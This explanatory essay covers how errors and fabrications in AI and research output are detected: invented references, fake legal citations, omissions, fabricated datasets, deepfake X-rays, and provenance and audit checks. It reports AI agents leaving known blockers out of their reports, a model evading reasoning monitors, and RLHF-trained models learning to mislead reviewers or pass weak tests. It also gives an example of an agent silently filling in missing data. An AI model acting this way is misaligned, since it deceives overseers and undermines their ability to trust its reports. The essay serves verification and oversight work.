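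Of 176 references, 35 (20%) were invented, 64 referred to a real publication but got at least one detail wrong, and 77 (44%) had no errors. Linardon and colleagues cite an earlier study of GPT-4, by Walters and Wilder, in which 18% of references were invented. The two studies used different topics, but their results do not suggest that the newer model was better.

The share of invented references was 6% for depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Researchers have studied the last two much less than depression. The theory predicts this pattern if papers on less common topics appear less often in the training text. The support is only indirect, because the study didn't measure how often any paper appeared there.

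The published article contains a plausible error of its own. Its abstract says that 20 of the 34 real references on body dysmorphic disorder were correct (59%), but its results section gives 10 of 34 (29%). The abstract's figure is easy to miss as an error because 20 of 34 is indeed 59%, which looks ordinary beside the 64% for depression. Adding up the counts reveals the mistake, since 20 plus the 41 and 26 for the other two disorders makes 87, and the article reports 77 correct references in all.

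### Four checks on a reference

Most references to journal articles include a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page for the article. GPT-4o supplied one for 33 of its 35 invented references. Twelve of these codes led nowhere, but the other 21 belonged to real, unrelated articles. The table shows the results of four checks on the 33 references.

| Check | What it asks | Invented references left | What can still pass |
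|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Are the authors, year, title, journal and DOI in the right form? | Up to 33 | A made-up DOI in the right form |
| Existence | Does the DOI lead to a publication? | 21 | An invented article with another article's DOI |
| Title match | Does that publication have the title in the reference? | 0 | A real article that doesn't support the claim |
| Reading | Does the article support the sentence that cites it? | 0 | A misreading, or an error in the article itself |

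The format check is the weakest because form is what a language model learns best. The existence check is less convincing than it looks. A person who clicks the link and sees a journal's website may be satisfied, but nearly two thirds of the invented references would pass this check.

Comparing each reference's title with the one its DOI leads to would flag all 33 invented references, but also 51 of the 135 real references with a DOI, because their DOIs were wrong or dead. Only 39% of the flags would be inventions. The other flags are still useful, since each points to a mistake that someone should correct. To tell the two groups apart, the software can search a database for the title, allowing for small differences because 22 of the 141 real references had a mistake in the title.

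The software should also compare the authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, describes a reference that would have passed a check of the title alone. The title was real and the conference was correct, but the authors were entirely wrong. They were all prominent in the field, so a knowledgeable reader would have found the list believable.

A checker has to read the article to find out whether it supports the claim. Suppose a review states that an app halved the number of binge-eating episodes and cites a real trial, with every detail of the reference correct. The reference would pass the first three checks even if the app made no difference in that trial. The 77 faultless references from GPT-4o would pass them too, but Linardon and colleagues did not examine whether the articles supported what the model had written. The share of bad references may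 therefore be higher than they reported.

A language model could do the first reading if it has to copy out the passage it relies on. Software can then search the article for that passage to catch invented evidence. A person still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, but reading a paragraph takes far less time than reading the whole article.

### Invented references in published papers

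GPT-4o is now an old model, and many current systems can search the web before they answer. But invented references still reach print, and in some fields they have become more common.

| Papers examined | Papers with invented references | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4,841 from the AI conference NeurIPS, 2025 | 53 | 1.1% |
| 17,842 from three language-technology conferences, 2024 and 2025 | about 300 | 1.7% |
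| About 2.5 million biomedical papers | 2,810 | 0.1% |

The NeurIPS figure comes from GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the company's software flagged references it could not find through web searches, databases or DOIs, and people then examined each one and confirmed that 100 were invented. For the language-technology conferences, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which software looked for each title in a database, allowing for small differences, and people searched for those it could not find.

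The biomedical count is from a study by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), they found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* found the most cases at the SIGCSE conference, with three invented references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. These figures also depend on how many authors use AI and how carefully they check its output, so they don't show that models invent more references than before. They are minimums because the researchers counted only references they could show to be false. None of these searches would find a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain.

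All these teams needed people for the last step because invented references are rare among real ones. The biomedical papers had about 50 references each, and affected papers had an average of 1.4 invented ones. At the early 2026 rate of affected papers, roughly one reference in 10,000 was invented. A title match that wrongly flagged 1% of real references would produce about 100 false alarms for each invented reference. In computing education, the team examined 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 were invented. Some of the rest may have been too, but the team could not prove it.

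Every affected NeurIPS paper had passed review by three to five experts, who were probably judging the research and had little reason to look up references that seemed normal. Readers can be just as trusting of pictures. *AI Slop in QC is getting out-of-control* (Sten Westgard, 2026) examines three AI-made graphics meant to teach laboratory staff about Levey-Jennings charts. All three contained errors, but they attracted mostly praise on LinkedIn, and nobody had corrected them when Westgard looked again. Three examples can't show how common such errors are, but these readers were presumably interested in laboratory work.

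### Invented cases in court

In court, the other side has a strong reason to look up every case that a lawyer cites. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of false AI-generated citations. Judges also find such errors themselves. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the federal court in Delaware discovered invented authorities in a brief that three lawyers were responsible for. One of them said he had received the brief at the last minute, and the court imposed sanctions of $3,000 on the other two.

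A search for the case name would miss some of these errors. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes three filings with "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings (a court's decisions on points of law). A search can show that a case exists, but someone has to read the judgment to check whether the court decided what the brief claims. The lawyer can no longer represent the plaintiffs in that dispute and has to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

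A corrected document still needs checking. Masnick reported on the news site Techdirt in June 2026 that lawyers for an American campaign group, caught citing cases that did not exist, had filed a corrected brief that cited more nonexistent cases. Looking up every citation before filing would have stopped both versions.

### Errors of omission

A checker can look up an invented reference, but omissions are harder to catch. If a summary of a patient's record leaves out a penicillin allergy, every sentence in the summary can still be true, and a check that compares each sentence with the record will pass them all.

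To find the omission, software has to take each item in the record and look for it in the summary. But a summary leaves out most things on purpose. If a record contains 200 items and a good summary mentions 20, this check will flag 180 omissions, of which perhaps one matters. It is more practical to list the few kinds of information that must never be missing, such as allergies, current medicines and test results that still need a response. A compulsory field for allergies also helps, but a model can wrongly enter "none known", which passes a format check because it is an ordinary entry.

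AI agents, which carry out tasks with files and programs and then report on them, can leave problems out of their reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, these two models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, the company's programming tool, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's summary, which refers to "known obstacles", so the models had apparently noticed the problems they left out.

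The way agents are scored in training may be one cause of these omissions. If the people or programs grading an agent's work see only the final report, a report that sounds complete may score better than one that admits a gap. This doesn't settle whether a model would also leave things out to mislead, and a reader could not tell the difference from the report.

For example, a manager asks an agent for a company's annual sales from four quarterly files. The files for the first, second and fourth quarters give 110,000, 120,000 and 130,000 euros, but the third is missing. The agent fills the gap with the average of the others and reports a total of 480,000. The report doesn't look suspicious, because the total is in the normal range and close to last year's 465,000, and the four figures add up correctly, but a quarter of the total is a guess.

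A check can expose this only if it has a record of the work, which should contain:

- the original task, with a list of the files it requires;
- every file, web page or database that the agent tried to open, whether it succeeded, and how much data came back;
- every command and test that it ran, with the result and any error message;
- the finished files, so that software can compare them with what the report claims.

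The software that runs the agent's tools should write this record, because an agent that leaves a missing file out of its report could also leave it out of its own log. The agent's written reasoning is useful alongside the record but should not replace it. Mowshowitz also relays OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

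Using the record, the software holds the sales report if the agent never managed to open a required file and the report doesn't mention the failure. It should ignore failures that the agent later corrected, since agents often mistype a file name and get it right on the next attempt, and holding every report after any error message would cause far too many false alarms. The software also needs the amount of data read from each file, because an empty file opens without an error and could leave the same gap in the total.

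An organisation can measure how well such a rule works by deliberately adding obstacles to tasks. For example, it could remove a required file from each of 100 tasks, count the reports that don't mention the missing file, and see how many of those the rule holds. Running the same tasks with all the files in place would give the false alarm rate.

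## Fabricated data and outputs selected to pass a check

A check can catch far fewer errors once whoever makes them knows how it works. A researcher who invents patients can choose values that reviewers will find believable. Training can have a similar effect on an AI system without any intent, because it rewards outputs that score well, including wrong ones whose errors the scoring doesn't detect.

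### Tests for invented research data

Psychologists and statisticians have developed tests for signs of fabrication in research data. One of the simplest is GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which checks whether a reported mean is arithmetically possible. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) gives an example in which 25 people rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 6.98. The ratings would have to add up to 25 × 6.98 = 174.5, which is impossible with whole numbers. A total of 174 gives a mean of 6.96 and a total of 175 gives 7.00, so the reported mean must be wrong.

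With whole-number ratings from 25 people, the possible means are 0.04 apart, so a mean invented at random to two decimal places fails the GRIM test three times out of four. With 50 people it fails half the time, and with 100 or more it never fails. When Brown and Heathers, who devised the test, applied it to articles from psychology journals, about half contained at least one impossible mean. Most of these were probably careless mistakes. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* that GRIM cannot detect fabrication by someone who invents 25 whole-number ratings and calculates their mean correctly.

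A related method, SPRITE, reconstructs sets of individual values that would produce a reported mean and standard deviation. It can expose results that are possible but absurd. For one study of children aged 3 to 5, the reconstruction suggested that some must have eaten 46 or more carrots.

Other tests need the individual values. If a computer measures response times to the nearest millisecond, the last digit is practically random, so each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about 10% of the time. People who make up numbers may favour some digits. Tests can also check relations between variables. For example, people who respond slowly on average usually also vary more from one response to the next. A fabricator might give every participant a believable average and standard deviation but overlook this link.

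### How well the tests work on invented data

*Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) describes two experiments in which researchers were paid to invent data. In one, 28 researchers made up results for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in. People take longer if the word names a different colour. Each researcher invented an average response time and a standard deviation for 25 participants, once for matching and once for conflicting colours. Each received 100 euros, and the three whose data were hardest to detect as fabricated received another 100. They didn't know which tests the research team would use. The team compared the invented data with 21 datasets from a large international project, which are almost certainly genuine.

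| What the test examined | AUC |
|---|---|
| Last digits | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| Relation between the standard deviations for the two kinds of word | 0.55 |
| Relation between the averages for the two kinds of word | 0.71 |
| Relation between each participant's average and standard deviation | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Size of the Stroop effect | 0.98 |
| How much the standard deviations differed between participants | 1.00 |

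Testing the last digits was no better than guessing at telling invented data from real data. Each test had only 25 numbers, or two or three per digit, so a moderate preference for certain digits would have been hard to see. A test of the first digits of the averages flagged all 28 invented datasets and all 21 genuine ones. That test relies on a law by which many collections of numbers contain far more that begin with 1 than with 9, but response times don't follow this law.

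Relations between variables were more informative, but the team estimated the normal relations from the same 21 genuine datasets it then used for comparison, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The invented data stood out most because their effects were too large. Only three of the 28 invented Stroop effects were within the range of the genuine ones, and most of the others were above it.

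The perfect score in the last row means that every invented dataset looked more suspicious than every genuine one. But at the usual 5% significance threshold, the test would have flagged all the genuine datasets too. An investigator therefore needs genuine data on the same topic to know what is normal, and there may be none for a new topic.

In the other experiment, 39 researchers invented only the averages and standard deviations for four studies of how a number people have just seen influences their estimates. With 36 genuine sets of results for comparison, the best method detected nine of the 39 invented sets and raised no false alarms. The invented effects were again too strong, with a median correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.66 in the genuine data.

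About half of the datasets in these experiments were invented. Hartgerink calculates that if only 2% of studies used invented data, a test that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 5% of honest studies would be right in 29% of its alerts. An earlier version of the work, *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), gives another reason against widespread automatic use: invented data may be irregular in one respect and normal in another, so passing a test doesn't show that data are genuine.

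### What a journal found in individual patient data

An investigator can check much more with patients' individual values than with published averages. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) assessed all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, the journal obtained a spreadsheet with the values for each patient.

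| | With individual data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Trial judged fatally flawed | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

"False data" included blocks of copied rows, figures taken from other papers, impossible values and wrong calculations, so some cases were honest mistakes. Carlisle, an editor of the journal, decided which trials were fatally flawed and called them "zombies". Carlisle used the label for incompetence as well as lying, and acknowledges that applying it is a matter of personal opinion. Mo and colleagues describe these 26% as fabricated, which goes further than Carlisle's definition.

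The 153 trials were not a random sample. At first the journal asked for spreadsheets only when a trial seemed suspicious, and eight of the 16 it obtained contained false data. In early 2019 it began to request them routinely from authors in seven countries with many submissions. About 43% of the 137 spreadsheets it obtained after that contained false data. The true share among all trials could be quite different, but the small drop from 50% suggests that many trials with false data don't look suspicious from the manuscript alone.

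A test of the published averages would have missed most of the trials with false data. In a randomised trial, chance alone decides how much the treatment groups differ in age, weight and so on before treatment begins. Carlisle calculated how likely each trial's starting values were on this basis. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had a probability above 1%, the threshold at which another leading journal had begun investigations.

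Even with the spreadsheets, Carlisle did not always notice the problem at first. Carlisle edited one paper through several revisions before noticing repeated sequences of numbers in its data. The authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. The journal published another trial after five revisions and requested its spreadsheet only that month. Carlisle found the copied segments after sorting the 536 rows by age, height and weight. Three other trials by one group of authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight changed. Carlisle discovered this only by looking at the three spreadsheets together.

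Rejection did not always prevent publication. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data were later published, three of them in *Anaesthesia*. For two of those three, the journal had first worked with the authors to correct errors that seemed unintentional. A fabricator can submit a paper to one journal after another until it passes, much as software can retry an AI output until it passes a check. *Ask, and it shall be given you* describes how *Anaesthesia* later widened its requests. For nine months in 2023 and 2024, its editors asked for patient data and statistical code for every randomised trial they sent to reviewers.

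### Datasets made by a language model

Language models can now do the tedious part of inventing a dataset. Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) measured how well forensic tests detect such data in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*. In November 2024, they used GPT-4o to make data for three fictional studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease. They made and tested 12 ordinary datasets, then made 12 refined datasets intended to pass forensic tests and tested those too.

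In the ordinary datasets, 103 of 304 tests (33.9%) showed a sign of fabrication. Some patients' names didn't match their sex, some first visits were at weekends, some ages were miscalculated, and some variables were almost unrelated to each other. In the refined datasets, only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) showed a sign of fabrication. Taloni and colleagues report 29.3% fewer signs, which is the difference in percentage points; the number of signs fell by 86%. Four of the 12 refined datasets passed as authentic, while others still had suspiciously shaped distributions or other faults.

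A low number of failed tests is hard to interpret because genuine data also fail some. If each test had a false alarm rate of 5%, genuine datasets would fail about 15 of 304 tests, one more than the refined datasets did. The number of failed tests would then not help an investigator tell whether a dataset was invented, though knowing which tests it failed still might.

In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) wanted data for teaching and research that raised no privacy problems, so they asked GPT-4o to generate records for 6,166 surgical patients with 13 variables each. Given only a description of the variables, the model produced a complete table with every value in a possible range and every BMI correctly calculated. But half of the patients had diabetes and half received a transfusion, compared with 10% and 5% in real data from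 a hospital in Seoul. A limit check on each patient would not have caught this, because any one patient can have diabetes or receive a transfusion.

The team then gave the model summary statistics from the Seoul data, such as the mean and standard deviation of height and weight. This time 12 of the 13 variables did not differ significantly from the real ones. The exception was BMI, which averaged 23.6 in the invented data and 23.3 in the real data.

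Barr and colleagues did not test relations between variables, but the BMI figures show that the model got at least one of them wrong. Tall people tend to weigh more, which keeps BMI within a fairly narrow range. If height and weight were unrelated, the table would contain many tall, light people and short, heavy ones, and BMI would vary more. For unrelated values, approximately,

(relative spread of BMI)² = (relative spread of weight)² + 4 × (relative spread of height)²,

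where the relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The published confidence intervals imply relative spreads of about 19% for weight and 5.3% for height. The formula then gives 22% for BMI, or a standard deviation of about 5.1. The invented data had one of about 5.2, compared with 3.6 in the real data. The real heights and weights must therefore have had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, and the invented ones almost none. Someone who checked each column separately would have missed this, but a simple plot of weight against height would show it.

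### AI-made X-rays

Images are harder to test than tables because few simple arithmetic checks apply to them. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study by Tordjman and colleagues with 17 radiologists from six countries. Half of the 264 X-ray images were real and half were made by AI. The radiologists, who did not know the study's purpose, first rated the technical quality of images that included some made with ChatGPT. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-made images.

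Once they knew that some images were artificial, the radiologists classified 75% correctly on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Guessing would give 50%. More experienced radiologists did no better than others, but specialists in bones and joints did better. Four AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 57% and 85% on the same images. GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, missed some of them but detected more than the models from Google and Meta did.

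An accuracy of 75% would be of little use for routine screening where fakes are rare. If one image in 1,000 were fake and radiologists correctly classified 75% of both real and fake images, only about one in 330 suspected images would be fake. In ordinary work, radiologists also aren't warned about fakes, and they are looking for disease.

Tordjman notes that fake X-rays often look too perfect, with very smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and unusually clean fractures. The invented Stroop effects were also too good. But a list of these visual signs is likely to become outdated as image generators improve. Mo and colleagues expect checks on research papers to become outdated too, because fabricators can adapt to any test that becomes routine.

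### Selection without intent

A system can also produce errors that pass a check even when nobody is trying to deceive. Suppose a model's answers to some hard questions are 50% right, 40% obviously wrong and 10% wrong but convincing. Reviewers approve 80% of the right answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 90% of the convincing wrong ones, which sound more certain than the right ones. In each round of training, the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to its approval rate.

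| Rounds of training | Right | Obviously wrong | Wrong but convincing | Approved by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 53% |
| 1 | 75% | 8% | 17% | 76% |
| 5 | 74% | 0% | 26% | 83% |
| 20 | 32% | 0% | 68% | 87% |

The first round removes most of the obvious errors and makes the model much more accurate. Soon few obvious errors remain, and further training mostly replaces right answers with convincing wrong ones. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who looked only at approval would think the model was still improving. The share of wrong answers that reviewers catch falls from 74% to 10%, although their judgement hasn't changed.

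The share of right answers declines only because the reviewers slightly prefer convincing wrong ones. If they approved 80% of both right answers and convincing wrong ones, the share of right answers would level off at 83%. If they approved right answers more often, the wrong ones would eventually disappear. Choosing the highest-scoring of many outputs has a similar effect to training. Simply retrying gives undetectable errors more chances to pass but doesn't make the model produce them more often.

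### Do people approve more wrong answers after training?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in real models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Collecting a rating for every answer would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the score.

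The experiment used two small language models. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs. The team recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers, giving them three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, giving them ten minutes per program. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

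| Task and source of the training score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. After training, the reading model gave selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that reviewers look for.

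The programming task is an especially clear example of how a weak score can lead to this result. In a trial run, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, 34 on average. The model learned to write programs that passed the reviewers' tests but failed some of the others.

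Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs in response to a hidden cue, but it did no better than chance on the errors that arose in this experiment. A detector that finds planted errors may therefore fail on errors that arise through selection.

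The main challenge to the experiment is *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, for which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code. During training on the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that about 87% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scoring model did not see the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The model in training could do little but guess and argue well. Wen's team replied that they limited the information by design because human reviewers also work with limited information, but the original paper doesn't mention the cuts.

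Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading task that used general preferences, with full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. But it no longer fell as the score rose, so the cuts don't fully explain the original result.

The new run did not include human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would still have approved more of the remaining wrong answers. The team also didn't repeat the programming experiment, although it found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut there too. The two studies can be reconciled because a convincing argument is the only way to gain approval when neither the model nor the score has access to the facts, whereas a right answer is usually easier to defend when both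 have access. The original percentages are weak evidence about normal training with good information, but they are more relevant to tasks where reviewers can't see or check the facts.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers and note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. The theoretical paper *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses a related failure, "deceptive inflation", in which a system learns to make its performance look better than it is.

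### Checks kept out of training

An organisation can use one set of checks to train or select a model and another only to measure it. If the pass rate rises on the first set but not on the second, the model has probably learned to pass the first set without getting better at the task. Wen and colleagues used the full set of program tests only for measurement in their experiment.

This defence fails when both sets miss the same error. If neither set compares a summary with the patient's record, a model can learn to invent plausible details that pass both. If a second group of reviewers also has three minutes for a long passage, they will tend to miss the same errors as the first.

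Separate checks also lose value when developers use the results to choose between versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions would all pass 90% of cases in the long run, and a developer tests each on 200 cases. The standard deviation of the score is about 2.1 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 94% by luck. The developer would have to test that version on new cases to find out that it is no better than the others.

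Hartgerink argues against keeping every detail of a check on research data secret, even though secrecy would make the check harder to evade. If only a few people know the tests, no one else can investigate a suspicious dataset, and a fabricator who evades the tests is less likely to be caught. A compromise is to publish how the checks work and keep only the individual test cases secret.

### Signed records of origin

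RSNA recommends attaching a cryptographic signature, linked to the technologist, when an X-ray is taken. The machine calculates a short code from the image and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the image came from that machine and that nobody has altered it. Unlike a search for overly smooth bones, this check doesn't get weaker as fakes become more realistic. RSNA also suggests invisible watermarks that store the owner's identity in the image.

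A signature can't show that an image belongs to the right patient. If someone deliberately X-rays a person with a broken arm under another person's name, the signature will still be valid, just as an analyser can correctly measure blood from the wrong patient. A nurse can also type an invented blood pressure into a signed record every morning, and the record will correctly show who entered it and when. Someone who steals the signing key can sign a fake. Older images have no signature, so a hospital can't treat every unsigned image as false.

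Registering a trial before it begins gives research a simpler record of origin. Mo and colleagues describe a review of trials that tested ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The reviewers checked for prior registration and ethics approval, among other things, and excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials. The remaining trials showed no clear reduction in deaths. Registration makes it harder to invent a whole trial afterwards or change its aims, but a researcher can still register a trial and then make up the patients.

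### Independent re-measurement

Repeating a measurement can expose fabricated data even when the data are perfectly consistent, because the new result doesn't depend on the fabricated numbers. A journal could ask another laboratory to analyse stored blood from a trial, and a clinic that doubts a recorded weight can weigh the patient again. Someone checking an AI agent's report can rerun the calculation from the original files.

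The second measurement has to be independent of whatever could have made the first one wrong. Jennifer Rufer had 44 false hCG results because the repeated tests shared the same weakness. If a fabricator supplies the blood for the second analysis, a laboratory may accurately measure a specimen from someone who was never in the trial. Some things can't be measured again, such as a patient's pain the day after an operation. Re-measurement also can't expose an invented value that happens to be close to the true one. If a researcher records a weight of 70 kg without weighing the patient, the record will pass if the patient weighs about 70 kg.

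### Random audit

A fabricator who knows the rules can design data to satisfy them, but can't prepare in the same way for an audit if a computer chooses the cases afterwards. The audit has to go back to the original source. Carlisle spent hours editing papers without noticing that their data were false, so rechecking the same spreadsheet may not be enough.

As with the audit of passed outputs, an auditor needs a larger sample to catch rarer errors. If only one of a trial's 100 patients is invented, an auditor who contacts 25 at random will miss that patient three times out of four.

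An audit can also miss fabrication if the source is false. A researcher who invents a patient may invent the medical notes too, and an auditor who compares the study data with those notes will find that they agree. The auditor could instead look for the patient in the hospital's admission records, which the researcher can't edit. This would expose an invented patient, but not made-up measurements for a real patient who attended every visit.
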